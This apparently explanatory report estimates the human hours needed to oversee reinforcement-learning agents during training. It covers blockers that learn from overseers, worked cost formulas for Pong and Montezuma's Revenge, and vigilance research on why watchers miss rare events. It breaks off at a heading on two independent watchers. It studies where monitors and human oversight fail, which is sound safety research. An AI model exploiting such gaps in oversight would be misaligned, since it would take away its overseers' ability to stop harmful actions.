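# The cost of human oversight during reinforcement-learning training

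## Why a learning agent needs watching, and what the watching costs

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for problems that require a sequence of decisions, such as driving a car or playing a game. The program, called the agent, learns by acting and observing the results. Under human oversight, a person watches the agent during training and stops it before it does something unacceptable. Some actions do harm that later learning cannot undo, and early in training the agent has not yet learned to avoid them. A person can prevent these actions only while watching. Training often takes millions of steps, and in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) judged it infeasible for a human to watch an agent through 100 million of them.

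### How the agent learns

A robot might deliver parcels on one floor of an office building, where the corridor passes the top of an open staircase. The robot's state at any moment consists of its position, its speed and the parcels it carries. It picks an action, such as "forward", "turn" or "stop". The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a reward, a single number that the designers use to express the goal. They might set +10 for each parcel delivered and −1 for each minute. Each round of state, action and result is called a time step.

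The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward grows. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the quantity to maximise as

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where s and a are the state and the action at each step, R is the reward, T is the last step and E is the average over everything that chance decides. Harm enters this sum only if the designers have attached a number to it.

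Many tasks are divided into episodes, each of which is one complete attempt. The robot's episode starts when it leaves the mail room and ends when it has delivered the last parcel or gone down the stairs. For a language model, an episode is one full transcript. In a simulator, starting another episode takes almost no effort, because the software puts the robot back at the start. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes errors are recoverable, for instance by limiting how bad a reward can be, by resetting the environment after every episode, or by supposing that the agent can get from any state to any other. None of these assumptions holds for a physical robot at the bottom of a staircase.

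To improve, the agent also has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as taking actions that don't look ideal given what the agent knows, but that help it learn about its environment. One common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability and otherwise picks the action with the best record so far. Another, R-max, treats unexplored actions optimistically. Neither method is designed to avoid danger. Suppose the robot acts at random one time in ten, has three actions to choose from, and passes the top of the stairs 30 times a day, making one decision there each time. Even if its best-rated action there is "turn", it will roll forward by chance about once a day (30 × 1/10 × 1/3).

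### Why a penalty comes too late

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer, who watches the agent and can stop its actions, considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The overseer would let the agent take a slow route to the third office, which is merely sub-optimal, but would not let it plunge down the stairs onto a visitor. Other papers define catastrophe by the size or permanence of the harm. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes actions that are orders of magnitude worse than ordinary mistakes, while Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, include any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. These definitions will mostly cover the same actions. The definition from Saunders and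 colleagues is practical because nobody needs to write the harm down as a formula, but it makes what counts as catastrophic depend on who is watching.

An obvious remedy is to attach a huge negative reward to the fall. To see why this fails the first time, consider Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

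new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the designers set the reward for a fall at −1,000. When the robot first reaches the top step, its estimates for "forward" and "turn" are both still 0. The −1,000 is in the designers' code, but it affects the robot's estimates only after the robot has gone over the edge and the environment returns it as r. The fall ends the episode, so no later reward counts, and the estimate for "forward" drops from 0 to −100. A reward of −1,000,000 would have lowered the estimate further, but it wouldn't have changed the chance of that first fall.

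Q-learning is model-free, meaning that the agent has no internal model for predicting what an action will do. Saunders and colleagues state that, without prior knowledge, such agents will not avoid a catastrophic action until they have tried it, or one like it, and experienced the result. Liaw and Plaut describe a simple version called the Heaven or Hell problem, in which an agent faces two actions, one with unboundedly good consequences and one with unboundedly bad ones, and can only guess which is which. Abstaining doesn't solve much on its own, because in their model an agent that abstains gets a reward of zero and learns nothing about what the action would have brought. A robot that refuses to go near the staircase is safe, but it never delivers to the offices beyond.

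Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain why designers cannot safely accept one fall and count on the penalty to prevent the rest if the agent stores its estimates in a neural network. Such a network often trains on a buffer of recent experience. As the robot gets better at avoiding the stairs, its old falls drop out of the buffer. Later updates then no longer keep the estimated value of going near the stairs low, and the policy can drift back towards the edge. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember not to. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state does not forget in this way, but such tables become unworkable in large problems.

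In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) warn that severe penalties for early violations can trap an agent in over-cautious habits, so that it never explores the risky places where the high rewards lie. Another approach replaces the penalty with a limit on expected harm. This limits only the average, so a limit of one fall per thousand deliveries, for example, still permits that fall. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), which concerns lane-changing by automated vehicles, notes that reducing long-term safety costs does not necessarily prevent individual hazardous actions early in exploration. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly objects to treating safety as one more reward term, because even a rare violation may be unacceptable during training.

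All of this applies to an agent that learns only from its own trials in the real world, but designers can reduce its reliance on them. The robot can practise in a simulator, although what it learns must then carry over to the real building, and people are especially hard to simulate. Imitating a human driver first gives it a much safer start, but Saunders and colleagues caution that small deviations from the human's behaviour, or later reinforcement learning, can bring the dangerous actions back. An agent with a good model of its world might work out that stairs are dangerous without trying them, much as chemists avoid substances to which nobody has ever been exposed. A programmer can forbid a known staircase with one line of code, though *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that hard-coding against every possible failure is unlikely to be feasible. These measures reduce the number of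 dangerous attempts, but where even one is too many, a person or an automated system must still block those that remain.

### Blocking, labelling and answering questions

A person can contribute to training at different moments, and the moment decides whether the contribution prevents harm or only teaches from it.

Blocking happens in real time. When the robot proposes "forward", the overseer sees the state and the proposal before the robot moves, and sends "stop" to the environment instead. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer also replaces the reward with a penalty, so the robot learns from the attempt without completing it. Blocking requires an environment slow enough for a human to react, which rules out intrinsically high-speed tasks, and a safe action that is available at that moment. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course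 just beforehand averts it. A fall down the stairs is locally avoidable if the robot is creeping towards the top step, but if it is already moving too fast to brake, the overseer would have had to foresee the fall several seconds earlier.

Labellers judge a record of what the agent has already done, perhaps by saying which of two attempts was better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that if the system needed a human reward immediately after each action, learning would stall while it waited, so designers collect feedback asynchronously, when it suits the people giving it. Unlike someone supervising a robot live, labellers can see what an action led to, replay it at any speed, and split the record among themselves. But labelling comes too late to prevent an accident in the recorded attempt, such as the robot falling down the stairs.

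Answering a query falls between the two. A query is a request by the training system for a person's judgement or action. Mathematical work usually calls this person a mentor. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent at each step either acts alone or queries the mentor, who shows it what to do in that situation. This prevents harm as long as the agent asks before acting and waits for the reply. It also makes safety depend partly on the rule that decides when to ask, and not only on the person. If that rule fails to flag the staircase, the oversight lets through a catastrophic action, called a false negative, even though the mentor has made no mistake. Saunders and colleagues therefore require such a rule to have no false negatives. They also sketch a hybrid in which the system holds back any action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar and sends it to a person to judge later, while the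 robot waits in the corridor for the answer.

A program can also take over the blocking. This program, called a blocker, is a classifier that learns to tell catastrophic actions from safe ones by training on the overseer's past decisions. It replaces the overseer once it reproduces those decisions well enough on examples kept out of its training.

### Five costs that are easy to confuse

Suppose the delivery robot trains for ten hours at one time step per second, while an overseer judges all 36,000 steps and intervenes to block 12 of them. If each intervention lasts five seconds, the overseer is in control for one minute. The intervention rate, the share of training time in which a person has control, is then under 0.2 per cent, although the overseer was present for all ten hours.

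The human time-cost of oversight is the number of hours the overseer is present, which is what an employer pays for. Saunders and colleagues estimate these hours by multiplying the number of judgements by the average time each one takes. This is sound when the overseer judges observations without a pause, but it would understate the hours of someone who waits between questions. Interventions also matter apart from the time they take. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* cautions that frequent interventions may leave the learned policy too dependent on the paper's external controller.

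Oversight can also slow training, even when it takes few human hours. A simulated robot might run at 50 steps per second. If a person has to judge each step and needs a second to do it, the same training takes 50 times as long. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that slowing an environment down for the overseer could make learning too slow for the method to work. Replacing the person with an automated blocker saves wages but uses computing power, because the blocker has to examine every proposed action for as long as training continues.

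Reducing one of these can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Suppose the robot now asks for help 200 times in its ten hours and otherwise acts alone. The number of judgements falls from 36,000 to 200. But if the questions arrive without warning and the robot cannot safely wait, someone still has to be there for all ten hours. If it can wait, and each answer takes three minutes to arrive, the person is free to do other work, but the waiting adds another ten hours to the training.

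Published studies measure oversight in different ways. Saunders and colleagues report the hours a person spent overseeing, while Plaut and colleagues count queries and aim for the query rate to approach zero as training lengthens. A low number of queries or interventions is therefore not by itself evidence that oversight took few hours.

Researchers have proposed four main ways of reducing the burden. Selective oversight requires a person only when the agent comes near a dangerous region, so the overseer can take a break when it is far from one. Under review under uncertainty, the system acts alone in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets out this rule formally. Handover keeps a person on watch for an initial period, then gives the work to an automated blocker. In sampled review, people inspect only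 part of the training record, usually afterwards, which may reveal a harmful habit but cannot undo actions the agent has already taken.

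## Estimates of the human-hours by arithmetic

How much human time a more efficient method must save depends on how many hours full oversight would take. A run of 100 million steps is too long to time directly, so the estimates for long runs come from multiplication. Saunders and colleagues supplied the formula and took its inputs from an experiment in which two of them oversaw an agent as it learned the video game Pong.

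### The formula

In their scheme a person judges every observation, meaning a state together with the action the agent proposes, until there is enough data to train a blocker. The human time-cost is then

C = t_human × N_all

where t_human is the average number of seconds per judgement and N_all is the number of observations the person judges before handing over. If the person never hands over, N_all is simply the number of steps in the run.

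A blocker needs examples of both safe and catastrophic actions. In most environments the safe ones pile up on their own, so the wait is for the catastrophes. Let N_cat be the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs in its training data, and let ρ, the catastrophe ratio, be N_all divided by N_cat. Then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and substituting this into the first line gives

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

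The substitution separates three quantities that have different causes, though it adds no information. The overseer and the display determine t_human. The classifier and the complexity of the danger determine N_cat. The agent's behaviour determines ρ, which is an average over the whole period of oversight and can change a great deal as the agent learns.

### Pong, with a beginner and with an expert

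A Pong player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. Saunders and colleagues declared a strip at the bottom of the screen forbidden and counted any move into it as a catastrophe, which is harmless in the real game but easy to recognise. Their overseers needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent tried to enter the strip once in every 166 observations, and the blocker's training data contained 120 such attempts:

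0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours

That is 19,920 judgements, with a new example roughly every two and a quarter minutes.

The agent in those hours was a beginner. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out of the strip, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. Saunders and colleagues then asked what the same 120 examples would have cost with an agent that was this careful from the start, perhaps because it had already trained in a similar environment:

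0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 2,670 hours

An overseer would have to work for 110 days without a break, or for a year and four months of 40-hour weeks, to train a classifier to recognise one strip of a screen. The overseer would wait about 22 hours for each example.

The whole estimate scales with the figure of 100,000. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the paper's four authors, shows an earlier draft in which ρ rises only to about 10,000, although the draft still uses 100,000 in the multiplication. With 10,000, the estimate would be 267 hours. Other measurements in the final paper favour the larger number. Late in training, the agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode, and an episode lasted about 1,000 frames, so it made roughly one attempt every 83,000 frames. The standard error on that rate is a third of its value,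 so 100,000 is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

Each example for the blocker takes t_human × ρ of human time, which increases as the agent becomes safer. The measures that designers would naturally take before training on a real task, such as imitating a careful human or practising in a simulator, make each hour of training less dangerous, but they all raise ρ and therefore the human time needed per example.

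An agent that attempts a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames may still need a blocker, because it would make about 1,000 attempts in a run of 100 million frames. Saunders and colleagues add that the designers of a pre-trained agent may be unsure whether its caution will carry over to the new environment.

Self-driving cars show the same effect outside a game. Evans lists the miles that companies' test cars covered per human intervention. Google's figure rose from 1,244 in 2015 to 5,128 in 2016, while Mercedes's was 2.0 in 2016. He also gives Google's total as 3 million miles in 100,000 hours, an average of 30 miles an hour. At that speed, a safety driver in a Google car would have waited about 41 hours per intervention in 2015 and 171 hours in 2016. Collecting 120 interventions would have taken about 5,000 hours in 2015 and 20,500 in 2016, compared with eight hours in the Mercedes. These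 comparisons are rough, because most interventions do not avert a catastrophe and the companies drove on different roads, but they suggest that the effect is not limited to Pong.

Collecting examples early therefore takes less human time. The Pong overseers judged about 20,000 observations, a tenth of the number the agent needed to learn caution. If they had started after the agent had learned it, each example would have taken hundreds of times more human time.

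### Montezuma's Revenge and the length of a run

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of underground rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues considered treating every such death as a catastrophe. They estimated that 2017 algorithms might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. The first form of the formula is the useful one here because the overseer has to stay until the agent has encountered the last ledge, however many examples the earlier rooms have supplied.

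They also put a floor of 0.1 seconds under t_human, since people cannot react much faster. At that speed, and at the speed of the Pong overseers, the cost is:

100,000,000 × 0.1 s = 10,000,000 s, or about 2,800 hours

100,000,000 × 0.8 s = 80,000,000 s, or about 22,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, the work would take one person 1.4 years at the physical limit of human speed and 11 years at a realistic pace.

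The paper gives only "at least a year" for the job and no time per frame. A calendar year has 31.5 million seconds, so a year of unbroken watching implies 0.32 seconds per frame. A working year would leave 0.07 seconds per frame, which is below the paper's floor. The round-the-clock reading is therefore more likely, and it matches how the paper counts its 110 days. Evans's slides give three years for 100 million data points, which implies 0.95 seconds for each. Different assumptions about the overseer's speed could fully explain the factor-of-three difference between the two estimates.

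A second ambiguity is whether the person judges frames or decisions. Atari agents commonly choose an action once and repeat it for four frames, so 100 million frames may contain only 25 million decisions. In a 2018 version of their paper, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, or 0.36 seconds each, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours at this rate. Multiplying 5 million by 0.36 seconds gives 500 hours. The result is exactly 125 hours if the 40,000 were decisions and the 5 million were single frames, which is probably what happened, though the paper doesn't explain it. Anyone comparing published estimates needs to check for this factor of four.

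The table applies C = t_human × N_all to six run lengths. The hours are calculated for this report, not measured, and a working year is again 2,000 hours.

| Observations judged | Example | Hours at 0.1 s | Hours at 0.36 s | Hours at 0.8 s | Working years at 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Pong, beginner agent, until handover | 0.6 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | A short benchmark run for Atari agents | 2.8 | 10 | 22 | 0.01 |
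| 5 million | Space Invaders, every frame | 139 | 500 | 1,111 | 0.6 |
| 12 million | Pong, careful agent, until handover | 333 | 1,200 | 2,667 | 1.3 |
| 25 million | Montezuma's Revenge, every decision | 694 | 2,500 | 5,556 | 2.8 |
| 100 million | Montezuma's Revenge, every frame | 2,778 | 10,000 | 22,222 | 11 |

### Lowering each factor

Faster judgement could reduce the human-hours at most eightfold, by cutting the time per judgement from 0.8 seconds to the minimum of 0.1. The careful Pong agent would still need 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. People can label recordings faster by taking the frames in batches, but Evans notes that labelling recordings can only limit catastrophes to a finite number.

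Lowering N_cat looks more promising, since human biology sets no lower limit on it. Saunders and colleagues suggest using classifiers that learn from fewer examples, and having overseers explain what caused a catastrophe as well as marking it. The explanations would add little time, because only the catastrophes need them. At ten seconds each, explaining 120 attempts takes 20 minutes. If that halved the number of examples the blocker required, it would save over two hours with the beginner agent and over 1,300 hours with the careful one. Evans also proposes blocking well before the real danger, which may give the classifier a simpler boundary to learn. In Pong this would mean a taller forbidden strip. The agent would enter it more often, so ρ would fall too, but the agent would lose some safe room to manoeuvre.

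Even when a blocker needs few training examples, someone also has to check that it works, which can take many more. A blocker that misses a fraction p of catastrophes has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of stopping all n catastrophes in a test set kept out of its training. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a perfect score on 120 catastrophes is still consistent with a miss rate of 2.5 per cent. Ruling out a miss rate above one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 catastrophes, which would take 111 hours at the beginner's ratio and 67,000 hours at the careful agent's. These figures assume that future catastrophes will resemble those in the test.

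The ratio ρ has the widest range, and Saunders and colleagues propose lowering it deliberately, with agents that explore aggressively at first or that have practised seeking out catastrophes in a simulator. At a ratio of 10, the 120 Pong examples would take 16 minutes. The overseer would have to stop the same 120 attempts, but they would come closer together, one every eight seconds. However, the examples may be of the wrong kind. A delivery robot that drives straight at the staircase supplies many near-identical attempts, but none in which it backs slowly towards the top step with a tall load blocking its sensors.

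### Agents that learn from less experience

If a human watches the whole training run, an agent that masters its task in fewer steps takes less time to oversee. If the human plans to hand over to a trained blocker, a fast learner can take longer to oversee because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, it quickly learns to avoid catastrophes and they become rare in the blocker's training data. Watching a whole run of N steps takes t_human × N, whereas collecting examples for a blocker takes t_human × ρ × N_cat, so the blocker saves time only if ρ × N_cat is smaller than N. For the careful Pong agent, ρ × N_cat is 12 million, so it would be quicker to watch the whole of any run shorter than that.

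Runs far shorter than 12 million steps now exist. In the Atari 100K benchmark, an agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is about two hours of human play per game. A person judging every step at 0.8 seconds each would need 22 hours per game, less than three working days. *EfficientZero*, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first to beat the human reference on both mean and median score with so little data. Its median was 1.160, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the median to 1.286. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a lower median, 1.045, for a simpler agent that builds no model of the game. That agent beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games.

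Results vary widely between games, which the averages don't show. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five large networks into one agent, which scored below the human reference in 16 of the 26 games. It did well at two of the games that Saunders and colleagues had used, scoring 16.6 in Pong against a human 15 and 28,899 in Road Runner against 7,845. But it scored only 60 in Private Eye against a human 69,571, 1,524 in Seaquest against 42,055, and 1,205 in Alien against 7,128. To save computing power, the researchers ran the agent with fewer learning updates per step than they think best, so its scores may understate what the method can do, but this is very unlikely to explain the thousandfold gap in Private Eye.

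The benchmark also leaves out games that demand advanced exploration or memory, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The evidence for that game comes from much longer runs. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent called Wayfarer that teaches itself extended manoeuvres, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder, and then chooses among them as single decisions. Its median score over five runs was 5,108, above the human score of 4,753. Two well-known agents, DreamerV3 and Rainbow, scored 2,524 and 0. But Wayfarer trained for 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions, which would take an overseer 11,000 hours at 0.8 seconds each. In the related game Pitfall!, no agent in the comparison achieved a positive score.

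At 0.4 per cent of training, which is about 200,000 decisions if the percentage refers to the full run, Lintunen and Machado could be certain that Wayfarer had seen only the first room. A human overseer would by then have watched for 44 hours, twice as long as an entire Atari 100K run would require, and would not have judged any ledge outside that room. Passing the first level requires visiting at least 15 of its 24 rooms. Two of the manoeuvres Wayfarer had learned by that point also kept it clear of skulls in rooms it had never entered, which is good for the agent but would give a blocker fewer skull collisions to learn from.

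Learners that need less experience have already made full oversight practical for simple games, since a person could watch the whole run within a week. For games whose dangers appear only after long exploration, the hours needed have not fallen in the same way since the 2017 estimate. A full Wayfarer run involves twice as many decisions as the run Saunders and colleagues had in mind.

### What the formula leaves out

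The formula has no term for rest. If an overseer takes ten minutes off in every hour, the 2,670 hours for the careful Pong agent become about 3,200 paid hours, and training must pause during each break unless someone else takes over.

The estimate also assumes that every judgement is correct. An overseer who misses 2 per cent of attempts will let through two or three real catastrophes while collecting 120 examples, and will label each one safe in the training data. A second person judging everything independently would catch some of these mistakes but would double the human-hours. Checking the labels afterwards takes far less time, though it cannot undo any harm the mistakes have already allowed. When an early blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting its 20,000 training labels, and the retrained blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths per frame.

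Designers often speed up training by running many copies of an environment at once. This doesn't change the total human hours, but it does change how many people must work at once. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes training on a set of games called Procgen with 128 parallel copies and a total of 25 million steps. At 0.8 seconds a step, one overseer would need 5,600 hours, and the other 127 copies would be idle at any moment. 128 overseers working in parallel could finish in 43 hours each. Evans suggests spreading live oversight over parallel copies in this way, which shortens the calendar time but doesn't reduce total wages.

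The formula's most serious omission is dangers that appear late in training. N_cat treats examples as interchangeable, but a blocker learns nothing about a loading dock from 120 attempts at the staircase. In all three games that Saunders and colleagues tested, the catastrophes could occur from the first moments of play. They estimate that keeping the overseer until the agent reached the second level of Road Runner would have increased the labour by orders of magnitude. Suppose the delivery robot trains for 30 days of ten hours and first enters the floor with the loading dock on day 29. The overseer must watch for at least 280 hours before then, even if all the staircase examples were collected on the first afternoon. An overseer who doesn't know about the dock cannot use the formula to work out when it is safe to leave.

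## Experiments on how well people watch for rare events

The formula for human-hours assumes a tireless, accurate overseer. Psychologists have tested people on similar work, watching for rare events, since the 1940s. Their experiments did not involve reinforcement-learning training, so applying the results to an overseer is an inference. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had tried to measure how fatigue affects people who give feedback to learning agents (*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*).

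*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments, in which people wait for brief signals, from visual search experiments, in which they examine a picture that stays on the screen until they respond. Vigilance experiments are the closer match for an overseer watching a moving robot. If the system pauses each proposed action until the overseer has judged it, the job is more like visual search.

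### How detection falls during a watch

In Mackworth's clock test, from the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and reported any double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that the volunteers detected reliably fewer signals after the first half-hour, and that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15 per cent drop in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work. Even for the beginner Pong agent, one person working the 4.4 hours without a break would spend most of that time past the first half-hour.

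A watcher may miss more signals because they become harder to tell apart from everything else, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity, or because the watcher demands stronger evidence before reporting one, which they call a stricter criterion. See and colleagues looked for losses of sensitivity in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of those conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. This is the drop between the first and last periods of a watch divided by a measure of the scatter in the data, not a percentage loss. Swets, who helped develop the theory behind these measures, had earlier put the statistically significant losses at about 20 per cent.

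In the 1970s, Parasuraman reviewed earlier experiments and found that watchers lost sensitivity only when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with a remembered standard. The fast condition in his own 45-minute listening test had 30 sounds a minute, while the Pong overseers judged 75 observations a minute. Slowing the task may not prevent these losses, though, because See and colleagues also found them in some slow tasks.

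Researchers still dispute why people miss these signals. In many of these experiments, false alarms are so rare that sensitivity is hard to estimate, and someone who daydreams for ten minutes gets much the same results as someone who has become less sensitive to signals and adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. For the overseer's employer, the missed signals matter more than their cause, except when choosing a remedy.

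*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four real-world studies of the decline in vigilance. In one, radar operators began to miss more targets after 30 minutes when searching for submarines and after 45 minutes when searching for aircraft. Another study, of 16 radar operators, found no decline. Trained overseers might therefore sustain their attention better than laboratory volunteers.

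### How rarity raises the miss rate

Even people who are not tired miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent and were quicker to decide that a picture had no tool.

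*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* repeats these figures and lists later demonstrations with driving hazards, moving displays, baggage X-rays and mammograms. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe put the usual miss rate at 30 to 40 per cent when targets appear in 1 to 2 per cent of displays. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's normal breast-screening workload over nine months. The expert radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers.

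The rarest targets with good figures come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

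Kunar and colleagues give three possible reasons why people miss rare targets: they stop searching too soon, demand stronger evidence, or press the wrong key. Some researchers discount part of the effect because volunteers can fix their own slips when the experiment lets them correct their last answer. An overseer can't correct a mistake this way once the action has reached the environment. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention.

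The careful Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. These attempts were a thousand times rarer than the tools in the 2005 experiment and at least 100 times rarer than most targets in these laboratory studies. Nobody appears to have measured a miss rate at this frequency, probably because showing someone 100 targets would take 10 million judgements, or 2,200 hours at 0.8 seconds each. The trend suggests a miss rate above 30 per cent, but the laboratory percentages don't carry over directly because a paddle entering a forbidden strip is much easier to see than a tool hidden in clutter. The beginner agent's attempts, at one in 166 observations, were already in the range where rarity makes people miss more targets.

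Missed catastrophes also add to the hours. If the overseer misses a fraction m of attempts, the agent must make N_cat / (1 − m) of them before the overseer has labelled enough for the blocker, and the formula becomes

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat / (1 − m)

If human overseers miss 30 per cent of the careful agent's attempts, collecting 120 labelled examples takes 171 attempts and 3,800 hours, compared with 2,670 hours if they miss none. At the 73 per cent miss rate for the rarest items in Airport Scanner, it takes 444 attempts and 9,900 hours. In the first case 51 catastrophes get through and in the second 324, which is a bigger problem than the extra hours.

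### How quickly a watcher can step in

An overseer who notices a danger must also act in time. The closest measurements of how quickly people do this come from self-driving cars that signal the driver to take control when they meet a situation they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the interval between that signal and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. Across 520 cases from the literature, the mean was 2.72 seconds, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

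The slowest drivers matter most for safety, and an average doesn't show them. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average, but the slowest took 16.3 seconds. Many drivers in such experiments are watching videos or doing other tasks when the request comes, so an overseer with a finger on a stop button should be faster.

But an overseer has to notice the danger without being prompted. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments in which drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 crashed while looking straight at the object. They had come to expect the car to deal with it. An overseer who has watched an agent behave well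 for 22 hours could easily form the same expectation.

These delays limit how fast training can run. If a danger becomes visible h steps before it is unavoidable, and the overseer needs t seconds to act, the environment can run at no more than h / t steps per second. Suppose the delivery robot's overseer can see a fall coming ten steps ahead. With a takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the environment can run at 3.7 steps per second, and 100 million steps would take 7,600 hours. With a 16.3-second response, the limit drops to 0.6 steps per second, and the same training would take 45,000 hours.

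Freezing the environment for each judgement removes the deadline. At 0.8 seconds per judgement, oversight would take 22,000 hours, which is slower than running the environment at the average driver's pace but twice as fast as running it at the slowest driver's. This works in a simulator, but not with a physical robot that is already rolling towards the stairs.

### Breaks and shorter shifts

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection. Klein and Feltmate also describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection and the slowing of responses.

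Adding a 30-second pause for every five minutes of watching would only raise the time needed for the careful Pong agent from 2,670 hours to about 2,930. Alternating half an hour on watch with half an hour off would double the paid time to 5,340 hours, unless the overseer can do other useful work in between. Neither schedule makes catastrophes more common, so a rested overseer would still be prone to missing them because they are rare.

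### Planted test events

Employers can make targets seem more common by planting false ones. Airport X-ray systems in many countries insert fake guns and explosives into images of travellers' bags, then notify the screener that the threat was a test.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of planted targets with students searching for letters. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, cutting misses by about a quarter. The false-alarm rate did not change significantly. A related experiment in the paper added 50 planted displays to 150 real ones. At that ratio an overseer makes a third more judgements, so overseeing the careful Pong agent would take 3,560 hours instead of 2,670.

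Planting fewer events would take much less of the overseer's time. If planted catastrophes make up a fraction q of all observations, they multiply the hours by 1 / (1 − q). Planting 1 per cent would add only 27 hours, but the 2005 experiment suggests that people still miss about 30 per cent of targets at that frequency. Reaching the 7 per cent miss rate would require planting catastrophes in half of the observations, which doubles the hours. No experiment has tested whether these miss rates hold when almost all the targets are planted.

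Becker and colleagues also found a serious limitation of planting targets. When people searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one of them, people did not get better at detecting the other. Similarly, planting examples of the robot falling down the staircase would probably not help an overseer notice its first approach to the loading dock. It is also impossible to plant examples of a danger that nobody has thought of.

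Methods that improve detection may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, but also led people to report more targets that weren't there. In reinforcement-learning training, each such error blocks a safe action and gives the blocker a wrong label.

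### Two independent watchers

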